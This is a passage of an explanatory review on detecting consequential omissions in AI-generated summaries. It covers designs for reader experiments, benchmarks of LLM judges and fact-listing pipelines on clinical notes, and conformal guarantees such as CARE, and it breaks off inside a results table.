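If each officer read several versions of the same file, the experimenter could compare officers with themselves and would need fewer of them. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, cite an estimate that detecting a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 1,000 people if researchers measure each person's response once, but 200 to 600 if they measure it twice. In their own experiments with 13,163 American adults, repeated measurement made the effects look slightly smaller, but they still recommend it for most survey experiments because it makes estimates more precise.

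Comparing readers with themselves probably won't work in an experiment on omissions. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) explains that such comparisons require three extra assumptions: everyone stays until the end, responses don't drift over time, and the effect of one version doesn't persist into the next. The last assumption fails badly here, because an officer who has read about the failed audit will still know about it when reading a summary that omits it.

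Liu and Zhang (2026) work out how such carryover distorts the result in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*. Suppose half the officers read the audit version first and half read the placebo version first, and the audit lowers approvals by 45 points in the first round. The officers then swap versions. If those who have already read about the audit remember it and keep rejecting the supplier, the groups don't differ in the second round. Averaging the two rounds gives an effect of 22.5 points, half the true one.

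Testing the data for carryover is not a reliable safeguard either. Liu and Zhang show that, under mild conditions, the test for carryover has less power than a test for the effect that uses only the first round. They recommend giving a substantive reason to expect equal carryover in both orders and reporting how large a difference in carryover would overturn the conclusion. The first round remains a valid experiment in which each person has seen only one version.

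A long break between readings, called a *washout*, might help officers forget. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) found a median gap of 14 days in radiology experiments and cites evidence that 50 days removed conscious memory of images, but a failed safety audit is probably more memorable than one scan among many. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* warns that readers' diagnostic criteria may change during a longer gap. Some readers also don't come back. In *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, 18 of 79 raters did not complete a second round after 14 days.

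*Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy* uses a careful version of this design. Specialists judged images of the cervix with and without one extra fact, the result of a cell test. One group judged the cases without the result first, and the other judged them with it first. The groups switched after six weeks. Of the 71 specialists who enrolled, 38 completed both rounds.

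A good compromise is to give each officer files on several suppliers but only one version of each file. An officer might read eight files, two in each of the four versions. Because no officer reads about the same supplier twice, memory of one version can't affect the response to another. However, an officer who sees a failed audit in the first file may start looking for audits in the others.

Practice also affects the results. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), physicians took an average of 12.5 minutes to answer questions about their first patient and 8.6 minutes for their last. The experimenter should therefore randomise the order of both files and versions, and check whether the officers' first files alone show a similar effect.

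### Readers who would have looked the fact up

Officers who always check the audit record would obtain the missing fact even in the summary group, a problem that List calls non-compliance.

Verma and colleagues' results suggest that whether physicians check the full record depends on the fact they need. When their eight physicians had both a summary and the full record, they used the summary alone for 69.5% of questions. The share was 82.7% for questions about heart procedures but only 27.6% for questions about reasons to avoid a common group of heart drugs. Omitting one of these reasons might do less harm than omitting a procedure, because physicians tend to check the record for it.

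The experimenter has to decide whether officers may open the full file. Forbidding it lets the experimenter measure how much the omission affects someone who depends on the summary. If officers can open the file, and doing so takes about as much effort as it would at work, the experiment measures the effect in ordinary use. The analysis of an experiment that allows this should keep every officer in their randomly assigned group. Excluding those who opened the file would leave less careful officers in the summary group, so the groups would no longer be comparable.

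Readers who look up the missing fact also make the effect harder to detect. If 30% of the summary group found the fact and then decided like readers of the source, the group's departure rate would fall from 15% to 12.6%. The experimenter would then need about 440 readers per group instead of 236.

Readers also respond differently to the same fact. Dlugos and colleagues distinguish *level noise*, where some professionals are stricter overall than others, from *pattern noise*, where they react differently to particular cases. Random assignment balances both on average, but the average effect can hide opposite reactions. If a fact moves 10% of officers from approval to rejection and another 10% from rejection to approval, the approval rate stays the same. Comparing experienced and inexperienced officers might reveal this, but it would require a larger experiment. Detecting a difference in effect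 between two equal-sized groups takes about four times as many readers as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

### What should the experiment measure?

The main outcome should be the officers' choice among all the options they have at work, including ordering an inspection. A probability or confidence rating would also show shifts in belief that don't change the choice.

Low confidence is also a useful sign that a decision is noisy, since Litvinova and colleagues found that less confident experts were more likely to reverse their decisions. An amount, such as the largest order the officer would place, may be an even better measure because it has direct consequences. If an omission shifted the average amount by half a standard deviation, an experiment with about 63 readers per group could detect it.

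The experimenter should report reading time, because a restored fact that prevents a few bad approvals might not be worth including if it slows every officer down. But an officer who doesn't know about the audit may decide quickly and wrongly, so time is a poor measure of whether an omission matters. The experimenter should also name the main outcome in advance, since testing four outcomes and reporting the most striking one would produce too many false positives.

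### Using a model to choose which facts to test

The supplier summary omits six facts. If the head-office move serves as the irrelevant fact, five remain to test. These can share the source, summary and placebo groups, so the experiment needs eight groups, or 1,888 decisions. Twenty documents like this would need 37,760 decisions, or about 6,300 hours of professional time at ten minutes each, which is roughly what Verma's physicians took per patient. Testing five facts also raises the chance of a false alarm. Lowering the threshold for each from 5% to 1% would offset this, but would raise the group size to about 350. The experiment would still miss facts that matter only in combination.

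Model readers are cheap enough to test every omitted fact before people are recruited. Generating summaries of 300 filings cost Lee and colleagues less than $10 with each method they priced, and having a model judge many short variants should also be affordable. The model would read the summary with each omitted fact added in turn, and again with irrelevant facts of the same length. It should report probabilities, and the experimenter should rank the omitted facts by how much more they change those probabilities than the irrelevant facts do. The four-group design would then test the highest-ranked facts on human readers.

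The final estimate should come only from the human decisions. A model's decisions can change because of a fact that people ignore, and some facts will rank highly by luck. Testing the high-ranked facts on people corrects both errors, but it misses any fact that the model wrongly ranked too low to be tested, as GPT-4o might have done with the defendant's remorse in the war crimes case.

The experimenter should therefore also test a random sample of the low-ranked facts. Suppose the model ranks the 100 candidates from the 20 documents, and people test the top 10 plus 10 drawn at random from the other 90. This cuts the number of facts people have to test by 80%. If none of the 10 random facts changed people's decisions, that would be somewhat reassuring, but about a quarter of the low-ranked facts could still change them. A larger random sample would reduce that uncertainty but require more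 human decisions.

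## Can automatic checkers find the missing facts?

Automatic checkers can find some missing facts, but they do much better when looking for particular facts than when judging whether anything is missing. In tests on clinical notes, the best methods flagged between a quarter and just over a third of the notes with a planted omission while raising few false alarms. None of the tests measured whether the missing facts would have changed a reader's decision.

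### Removed text is harder to spot than inserted text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave language models two versions of the same document and asked which lines were missing from the second. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code, and the second version lacked about a tenth of the lines. A simple program that compares the versions line by line could identify the missing lines without error.

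The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 96.0 on number sequences but only 40.0 on code. Fu and colleagues also tested three models on the reverse task, finding lines from Harry Potter inserted into the poems. All three scored about 99.5 on this task, but between 30 and 74 at finding removed lines.

The models tested in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score much higher. The project's website also covers 14 models, and the same model scores highest, so it doesn't show how much newer models have improved.

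Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism that controls how much each part of a text influences a language model's processing of the other parts. Each part of the text supplies a "key" that the mechanism can match, so it can match an inserted line but not a removed one, which has no key. To test this, they put a placeholder wherever a line was missing. Claude's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and the two weaker models improved by about 17 and 22 points.

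The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a placeholder also shows how many lines are missing and where, which would help a person too. Nobody checking a real summary could use placeholders, because placing them requires knowing what is missing.

Checking a summary is harder than this in two ways. A summary rewords what it keeps, so a checker has to recognise the same fact in different words. A summary is also meant to leave out most of its source, so the checker has to distinguish omissions that matter, such as the failed audit, from those that don't, such as the head-office move.

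### Clinical notes with a known gap

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM judges can find omissions in clinical notes when given the consultation transcript. The test required notes that were certain to be missing a particular fact.

Clinicians' own notes could not be assumed complete, because the notes checked in two public collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 material discrepancies with their transcripts. Some notes turned a tentative statement into a definite one. For example, one doctor told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded it as a firm diagnosis. A judge scored against such notes could be marked down for correct judgments.

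Fox and colleagues therefore built their own set in four steps:

1. A language model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and other model calls checked the list for unsupported or trivial entries.
2. A model used the list to repair the clinician's note, producing a "clean" version.
3. Another model located every place where the clean note stated a chosen fact, and a program deleted one or all of those statements.
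4. Models from two different families checked that the deletion had worked and that the note still read naturally.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because 32% of the facts in the clean clinical notes appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed the final check, and Fox and colleagues discarded the rest.

The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, some carried over from an earlier version. Each pair is a clean note and a copy with one flaw. The copy omits a statement in 298 pairs and adds or alters one in 202. Most of the results below come from 495 of the pairs, which include 293 omissions and 112 different clean notes. The clean notes are only relatively clean, since 17 of the 98 clinician notes still failed the strictest check after repair.

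### How well did the judges do?

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge, which differed in three ways. The judge was told to check either faithfulness alone or both faithfulness and completeness. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note either once, or eight times with the answers combined.

One of the two performance measures, *paired discrimination*, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its clean copy, with each tie counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The best judge scored the flawed note lower in 43% of the omission pairs and tied in 41%, which comes to about 0.63.

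In practice, though, nobody has a clean copy for comparison, so the judge has to assess each note alone. *Single-note detection* is the share of flawed notes it flags this way. This share means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean notes the judge flags, because a judge that flagged everything would catch every flawed note.

| What the judge checked and how | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
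|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness, yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
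| Faithfulness and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The results in the first four rows are unsurprising because those judges had no instructions to look for omissions. The judges in the last four rows were told to check completeness, but they still reached only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered statements. The two that flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions also flagged almost a third of the clean ones.

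People may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, and about the same share of planted errors. The task was different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that human reviewers miss many of both.

The results also depend on the model and its settings. The eight judges all used the same model with step-by-step reasoning turned off, to match the budgets of typical commercial checks. When Fox and colleagues gave one of the completeness prompts to a Gemini model, the results were modest but usable: it flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the clean ones. Its paired score was still much lower for omissions (0.68) than for added or altered statements (0.96). The weaker performance on omissions therefore seems more general than the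 near-total failure on single notes.

### Why didn't better prompts help?

The table shows the effects of three remedies. On average, telling the judge to check completeness raised its paired score on omissions by 0.052, asking for a score instead of a yes or no raised it by 0.053, and asking eight times raised it by 0.036. On single notes, these changes mostly affected how often the judge flagged notes, whether or not something was missing.

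Rewording a judge's instructions helped a little in one case. The judge, which Fox and colleagues already used commercially, was instructed not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction did not improve its detection of omissions, but adding an explicit request to report important omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% with no increase in false alarms. However, the false-alarm rate was 12.1%, above the 10% maximum that Fox and colleagues set for a usable detector. That limit is a matter of judgement, and a hospital with time to check more flags might accept 12%.

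The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. It runs a judge on examples, has a second model read descriptions of the judge's mistakes and rewrite its instructions, and keeps the rewrites that score better. The best rewrite raised a whole-note judge's paired score by only 0.004 on 47 consultations that GEPA had not used.

An earlier GEPA search had produced a more interesting prompt, which had the judge list the transcript's facts first and then check the note for each one. This is a good strategy, but the judge could not follow it properly during the search because its reasoning was turned off and its answers had to be short.

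### Listing the facts first

An automatic checker can list the facts in the source and ask a judge whether the summary includes each one. A question like "Does this summary mention that the supplier failed its latest safety audit?" gives the judge something more specific to check than "Is anything missing?" Schumacher and colleagues took this approach in MED-OMIT, but their method could be too strict. In one case, the summary mentioned a patient's low-sodium diet, but the method still marked a fact as omitted because the summary didn't list the particular foods she was avoiding.

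The *pipeline* that Fox and colleagues recommend works as follows:

1. One model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. This gives about 39 facts per consultation.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported entries, then grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A judge decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all, and the pipeline takes a second look at facts that seem to be absent.
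4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The checker detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. It detected 39.7% of the notes that had lost a critical fact.

The last step matters because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the share of facts a note covers. Coverage averaged 95.3% in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with omissions. On a smaller set of pairs, flagging notes with low average coverage detected 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6% with the same false-alarm rate. Fox and colleagues devised the rule after seeing those results, which could have made it look better than it is, but it did slightly better on the pairs they had not used.

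Having the list helps, but most of the improvement seems to come from giving a separate verdict on each fact. On the smaller set, a judge giving one overall score had a paired result of 0.570 without the list and 0.634 with it. Letting that judge reason at length as well as read the list raised the result to only 0.699, while a simpler version of the pipeline, which judged each fact separately, reached 0.786.

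The second successful method was GEPA's list-and-check prompt, this time with reasoning turned on. In a single call, the judge lists the facts, checks them and scores the note, and any note scoring below 10 is flagged. This method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones.

One such call cost about 5 cents, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline if each consultation has only one note. But the 36.9% comes from a majority vote over three runs, which would presumably cost about 14 cents. A single run detected slightly more omissions but flagged up to 9.8% of clean notes.

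The pipeline identifies the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, while the single-call method gives only a number, so someone would have to reread the note against the transcript to find the omission. But the single-call method also remained very good at detecting added or altered statements, with a paired score of 0.978. The pipeline scored only 0.661 on those, because an invented statement doesn't remove any listed fact from the note. Anyone using the pipeline would need a separate faithfulness check.

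Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an important omission and both methods perform as they did on the benchmark. The pipeline would flag 37 of the 150 and 23 of the other notes, so about six in ten flags would be right. The single-call method would flag 55 of the 150 and 53 of the others, so about half would be right. Either method could save a reviewer a lot of time finding bad notes.

The pipeline would not be much use for certifying good notes. Of the 940 notes it passed, 113 would still have an important omission, so a pass would lower the chance of one only from 15% to 12%.

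### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

In 57 of the 293 omission pairs, Fox and colleagues removed the main statement of a fact but left a second full statement elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of these notes. The single-call method flagged four, or 7%, which is about its false-alarm rate.

If an omission is content the summary does not convey, these notes have no omission, and a checker is arguably right to pass them. Without those 57 pairs, the pipeline's detection rate rises to about 31% and the single-call method's to about 44%.

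Fox and colleagues nevertheless consider these cases the main open problem. Across the benchmark, 61 pairs have a surviving statement of this kind. In 55 of them, it is under a different heading from the deleted statement, where a reader could miss it. But in 37 of the 61, it is in the assessment and plan, which another doctor is quite likely to read.

The disagreement is about how people read notes, so an experiment with readers could settle it. Some would read the fact under its usual heading and others only under the second heading. If both groups made the same decisions, a checker could safely ignore which heading the fact appears under. If not, it could check coverage section by section, as Fox and colleagues suggest.

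### Which missing facts count as critical?

The pipeline's rule can be no more reliable than the severity grades it uses. Agreement between models rose from a kappa of 0.18 without a written rubric to 0.66 with one, but this overstates the rubric's benefit because the second pair of models also graded easier items. On the original, harder comparison, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56 when the models used the rubric, which is still a large improvement.

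The rubric works through three questions:

- If the error stayed in the note, would a competent doctor plausibly do something different? If so, the fact is critical.
- Does the error create a safety risk later on, for example by hiding an allergy? If so, the fact is also critical.
- Does it materially weaken the note as a record? If so, the fact is supporting. Otherwise it is peripheral.

When Fox and colleagues built the benchmark, two models graded each fact and the team kept the lower grade. An independent clinician later used the rubric to grade 12 errors from the team's audit of commercial scribes, without seeing the existing grades. Nine of the clinician's grades matched, and the other three differed by one level.

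The pipeline's own grades were less accurate. A physician regraded ten facts that the pipeline had graded critical and at first agreed on only one. After seeing the pipeline's grades and reconsidering, the physician agreed on six. All ten facts seemed clinically important, but many were less serious than the pipeline had graded them.

The rubric's first question nearly matches the definition of a consequential omission, but a grader can only guess the answer. To find out how often "critical" omissions change decisions, researchers would have to restore the missing facts for real readers and compare how often decisions change with the rate for "supporting" facts.

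### Does the benchmark favour its own method?

Fox and colleagues used the same model to list facts from transcripts both when building the benchmark and when detecting its omissions. They found that this detection method worked well, but a method can look better than it is when it resembles the test so closely.

The paper gives three results in reply. A different list-and-check method, which used its own prompts and another model to list the facts, scored 0.801 on the same pairs, about as well as the simpler pipeline. The listing model also recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for a separate set of consultations. Finally, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best whole-note judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

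The first two replies are fairly convincing evidence that the result does not depend on one set of prompts or on how one model identifies facts. The third is weaker because the physician was one of the authors, and in six of the ten notes the pipeline had just named the fact that the team had removed.

None of the replies shows that a doctor would consider the altered notes deficient. Like the benchmark, all the list-and-check methods assume that important facts from the transcript belong in the note, but a good doctor might leave some out. Fox and colleagues acknowledge this and call the lack of independent clinical judgements on the omissions their main unresolved issue.

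They also have a commercial interest in the answer. They work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and they designed the pipeline they recommend. In their favour, they published the note pairs, prompts and judgements on the benchmark, so other researchers can check the main results. They also reported that their own commercial judge did badly, with a paired score of 0.518 on omissions, and that their recommended settings failed on notes from actual products.

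### What happened on notes from commercial scribes?

For that last test, Fox and colleagues used 261 notes from their audit of three commercial scribes. The audit had verified at least one omission in 87 of the notes and found no errors in the other 174. The team kept each method's rule from the benchmark for deciding when to flag a note.

| Method | Benchmark: notes with omissions flagged | Benchmark: clean notes flagged | Scribes: notes with omissions flagged | Scribes: notes without findings flagged |
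|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best whole-note judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single-call method | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both new methods found more of the omissions, but their false-alarm rates rose seven- to eightfold, probably mainly because ordinary notes leave out more than the benchmark notes do. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent from each scribe note, compared with 1.1 on the benchmark. The single-call method depended on notes without findings scoring exactly 10, but only 55.8% of such scribe notes did.

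Some alarms counted as false may be correct. The audit's strict standard rejected many suspected omissions, so a note with no confirmed omissions could still lack something important. The true false-alarm rates are probably lower than those in the table, though nobody knows by how much.

The single-call method became usable again with a new cut-off that flagged only scores below 8. It then detected 32.2% of the notes with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the others. Fox and colleagues chose that cut-off on the same notes they used to measure its performance, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new notes. They did not adjust the pipeline's rule in the same way.

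A hospital would have to set its own cut-off using notes from its own scribe. Under the original rule, the single-call method's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. Setting a cut-off requires people to check a sample of notes for omissions, which is the slow work that automatic checkers are supposed to replace. The sample could be fairly small, but the hospital would need a new one whenever the scribe changed substantially.

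The pipeline was better at explaining omissions than at avoiding false alarms. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with verified omissions, and in 34 of those 45 it named a fact that matched one the audit had found. A program judged the matches by comparing words, so the 34 is approximate. Even so, a reviewer could usually use the explanation to find the missing fact.

### Learning importance from clinicians' past summaries

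A checker can also find content missing from a summary without judging its importance. Lin and colleagues describe EmbedKDECheck, a 2025 method that represents pieces of the source and the summary as embeddings and flags source pieces with few summary pieces nearby. This takes little computation, but a method like this could flag the supplier's head-office move as readily as its failed audit.

Lin and colleagues' own method, OmitEHR, uses summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use to learn which information is important. The team had GPT-5-mini label each of 2.9 million sentences from the records of 5,000 hospital admissions by whether the clinician's summary of the stay reflected its content. They then trained a much smaller model on 3,500 of the admissions to predict the probability that a clinician would include each sentence. The model uses the sentence's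 wording, its place in the record and the sentences around it.

To check a new summary, OmitEHR ranks all the sentences in the record by this probability. A language model then checks whether the summary covers the top 100, and any it misses become candidate omissions. This took 18 to 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary, depending on the language model. Having a language model judge the importance of every sentence, as Bedi and colleagues do in CARE, made the process about six times as expensive. Labelling the old records cost $678, but a hospital would have to do that only once.

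Two clinicians then reviewed machine-written summaries of 25 admissions. For each summary, they saw the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR and ten from a version that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance, without knowing which method produced which list.

| Mean per summary, out of ten candidates | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
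| Confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

The advantage is large, and larger still when both clinicians had to agree. The two methods did about equally well on their first candidate, so the advantage comes from the later candidates. OmitEHR removes only exact duplicates, so some of the confirmed sentences may report the same fact in different words. The number of distinct facts missing from each summary could therefore be lower than 5.64.

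The clinicians may also have been too ready to confirm candidates. Each candidate came with a short background explanation written by a language model, and the lists contained no decoys that the clinicians should have rejected. These problems affected both methods, so they cast more doubt on the totals than on the comparison between the methods.

The review shows how many of OmitEHR's candidates were good, but not how many omissions OmitEHR missed. Measuring that would have required the clinicians to read about 580 sentences per admission. A test on the 750 admissions from which the 25 were drawn gives some indirect evidence. The top 100 sentences contained only 52% of those that GPT-5-mini had labelled as reflected in the clinician's account. The rest would never have reached the coverage check, although many probably repeated or merely supported content that did. A version of the model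 trained to find sentences that the clinician's account stated directly put 79% of them in its top 100.

OmitEHR's lead in predicting what clinicians include is less certain than its lead in the review. In the larger test, it was slightly better than GPT-5-mini at ranking included sentences above the others (0.828 against 0.806, where 0.5 is chance). But GPT-5-mini produced the labels for both that test and OmitEHR's training. On 300 sentences that clinicians labelled, GPT-5-mini scored 0.857 and OmitEHR 0.820, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

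The larger limitation is that OmitEHR learns to predict what clinicians included in past summaries, which only partly matches what their readers needed. If doctors at a hospital habitually leave out a type of symptom, the model will tend to learn that it doesn't belong in a summary.

Checkers can also miss facts that readers rarely need. Suppose a company trained a similar checker on its buyers' old summaries of supplier files. The buyers would seldom have mentioned that a factory closed for two weeks in August, because it seldom mattered. The checker would rank the closure low and might never check for it in a new summary, even if the officer reading it needed a delivery in mid-August.

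Lin and colleagues propose adapting the model to the clinician requesting the summary, their specialty and the clinical question. This could help the officer if the system had the delivery date and the old summaries included enough similar cases to learn from. For rarer needs, the officer could give the checker a list of conditions that would rule a supplier out and have it search the full file for each one.

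## Can testing before deployment find the gaps that matter?

Testing before deployment can find the omissions that testers know to look for and put an upper limit on how often they happen, but it can't show that a summariser will never drop a fact that changes someone's decision. Statistical guarantees, human review and monitoring after release lower the remaining risk but don't remove it.

### Why a test cannot cover everything

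The argument against relying on tests has three premises:

1. Testers don't know everyone who will read a summary, or what those readers will decide.
2. Severe omissions are rare, so a test of ordinary size may contain none.
3. People disagree about which omissions are important, so they disagree about what counts as a failure.

Testing the supplier summary on purchasing officers would give no reason to treat the omission of the August closure as serious, but a manager who urgently needs parts that month might later find the summary on file and place an order. Unknown readers are much less of a concern when a summary has one fixed use and nobody keeps it afterwards.

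*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* used two models to grade the importance of 613 facts. Even with a written rubric, they disagreed on 93. Two clinicians who labelled the same 15 consultations for Bedi and colleagues also disagreed. One marked 27 source sentences as important omissions and the other marked 31, but only 21 were on both lists. A summariser could therefore pass a test by one clinician's standard and fail it by the other's.

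I think the premises are true and support the conclusion that testing will miss some consequential omissions. They don't show how many, which depends on the size and design of the test.

### How many clean summaries are enough?

If a fraction *p* of summaries contain a severe omission, the chance that *n* randomly chosen summaries contain none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* after *n* clean checks is the value that makes this chance 5%:

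(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 60 summaries without a severe omission show only that the rate of severe omissions is probably below 5%, and 300 show that it is probably below 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 summaries without a severe omission, or about 4,700 if one has a severe omission.

Pilots in hospitals are often much smaller than that. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a surgical team that tried an AI assistant on 62 consecutive patient charts in September 2025. The team rated 84% of the summaries highly for accuracy but rated 45% negatively for being thorough without omitting pertinent information. Sixty-two charts were enough to reveal such a common problem, but if a severe omission occurred in 1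 chart in 100, the pilot would have had a 54% chance of including no examples of it.

A summary can be counted as clean only after somebody has compared it with its source. In a trial by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians took 11.4 minutes on average to review a summary without help, so 3,000 reviews would take 570 hours. The clinicians also found only about half of the labelled omissions. If reviewers catch severe omissions at the same rate, they would need 6,000 apparently clean summaries, or 1,140 hours of review, to support the same claim.

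The bound applies only to the mix of documents in the test. If 1% of patients have a particular rare disease, 3,000 random summaries will include about 30 of them. Even if none of those 30 summaries has a severe omission, the severe omission rate for those patients could still be as high as about 10%.

Testers can get around some of this by creating the rare cases themselves. For example, a developer could insert a failed safety audit into 450 supplier files and check whether each summary mentions it. If they all do, the summariser probably drops failed audits less than 0.67% of the time. In the earlier example, 15 of every 100 suppliers had failed an audit, so fewer than 1 summary in 1,000 would omit a failed audit. The developer reaches the same bound with 450 files instead of 3,000, and only has to check for one fact in each.

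This works well for facts that testers can name in advance, such as drug allergies. It won't catch the omission of the August closure if nobody thought to test for it. An inserted sentence may also be easier to notice than a real one buried in an appendix.

### Setting a cut-off with a guarantee

*Conformal methods* allow some omissions but control how many. They take a program that scores sentences and use a set of labelled documents, the *calibration set*, to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate on new documents below a chosen limit. The limit holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but poor scores lead to a more cautious cut-off, so the program keeps or flags more text. The new documents must come from the same population as the calibration set.

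Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, used this approach to build summaries out of sentences copied from the source. A language model scores each sentence's importance, and the program keeps the sentences that score at or above the cut-off. Suppose the user wants at least 80% of summaries to keep at least 80% of the important sentences. For each of 100 calibration documents, the program finds the highest cut-off that would still keep 80% of the sentences labelled important. It then sorts these 100 values and uses the 20th lowest. At that cut-off, 81 of the 100 documents keep enough. The guarantee for a new document is

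P(share of important sentences kept ≥ *β*) ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *β* is 0.8 and *α*, the failure rate that the user will tolerate, is 0.2.

The method did what the theory predicted, but the summaries were long. Experts had marked about 10% of the sentences in earnings call transcripts as important. Even with the best scoring model, the summaries had to keep 63% of the sentences to meet the 80% targets.

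Asking a model for a complete summary was less reliable. Kuwahara and colleagues told GPT-4o mini what share of the important information to keep and gave it ten examples. Between 55% and 70% of its summaries kept enough, short of the 80% target. The model did much better when it rewrote sentences selected by the conformal method, and its summaries were just as concise. However, the guarantee no longer holds after rewriting, because the model may drop important information.

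Kuwahara and colleagues point out that a doctor and a hospital administrator could each label the calibration documents according to their own needs and get their own cut-offs. This is a good solution for readers the developer can identify, and 50 labelled documents gave results comparable to 100. An unanticipated reader still has to rely on someone else's labels.

### How CARE chooses which sentences to show

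CARE, a system by Bedi and colleagues, leaves the machine-written summary unchanged and flags sentences for a reviewer. It flags summary sentences that may be hallucinations and source sentences that the summary may have omitted.

The hallucination flags need only one threshold, which CARE sets by *conformal risk control*. A calibration document counts as a failure if it contains a hallucinated sentence that CARE doesn't flag. With *n* calibration documents and a target of 15%, CARE picks the threshold with the fewest flags for which

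(failures + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.15.

With 99 documents, up to 14 may fail. The extra 1 is for the next, unseen document, which is assumed to fail. This protects against a calibration set that happens to contain few failures.

A judge model, GPT-5-mini, rates every source sentence five times for importance and five times for whether the summary covers it. CARE averages the ratings and shows the reviewer a sentence only if its importance score is at least *τ* and its non-coverage score is at least *γ*. In the supplier's file, the failed audit would probably score high on both, so the reviewer would see it. CARE should hide the important on-time delivery figure because the summary already includes it, and the omitted head-office move because it is unimportant.

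CARE calibrates the thresholds against GPT-5's labels of the true omissions, which use a human-written summary as a guide to what is important. The quantity that CARE controls is a *fractional loss*:

loss = (true omissions that CARE does not show) ÷ (all true omissions in the document).

If a document has 20 true omissions and CARE shows 19 of them, the loss is 5%. A document with no true omissions has a loss of zero. Bedi and colleagues' main target was an average loss of at most 15%, with 95% confidence.

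The thresholds have to be calibrated together because each can hide a true omission. Suppose an importance threshold alone hides 12 of 100 true omissions, which is within the target. A developer then adds a coverage threshold to shorten the list, and it hides 10 more that the judge wrongly marked as covered by the summary. The loss is now 22%. When Bedi and colleagues added an uncalibrated coverage threshold, the average loss rose to between 18.8% and 49.8% on their five document collections, above the target in every case.

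CARE instead puts 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that show the most sentences. It tests each pair in turn to see whether the calibration data rule out an average loss above 15%, and stops at the first pair that fails. Of the pairs that passed, it uses the one that shows the fewest sentences. This procedure, called Learn-Then-Test, fixes the order in advance because a developer who tried all 441 pairs and kept the best-looking one might pick a pair that did well by chance.

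Calibration requires at least 19 documents. The best possible result is a loss of zero on every document. If the true average loss were 15%, the chance of that result on *n* documents could be as high as 0.85<sup>*n*</sup>, which must be 5% or less for 95% confidence. It is 5.4% with 18 documents and 4.6% with 19. With fewer than 19, CARE can't certify any thresholds and shows the reviewer the whole source.

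This is the same calculation as the rule of three, which gives 3 ÷ 0.15 = 20. CARE can therefore give a guarantee from so few documents only because it allows a 15% loss. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 labelled documents. Kuwahara and colleagues' guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Even so, a failure rate of 0.1% would require at least 999 documents, and with exactly 999 the cut-off would depend entirely on the worst one.

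### What the guarantee delivers

CARE met its target on all five collections. The table shows averages over 100 random divisions of the documents into calibration and test sets.

| Documents | Source sentences shown to the reviewer | Average share of omissions not shown | Documents with at least one omission not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 26.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
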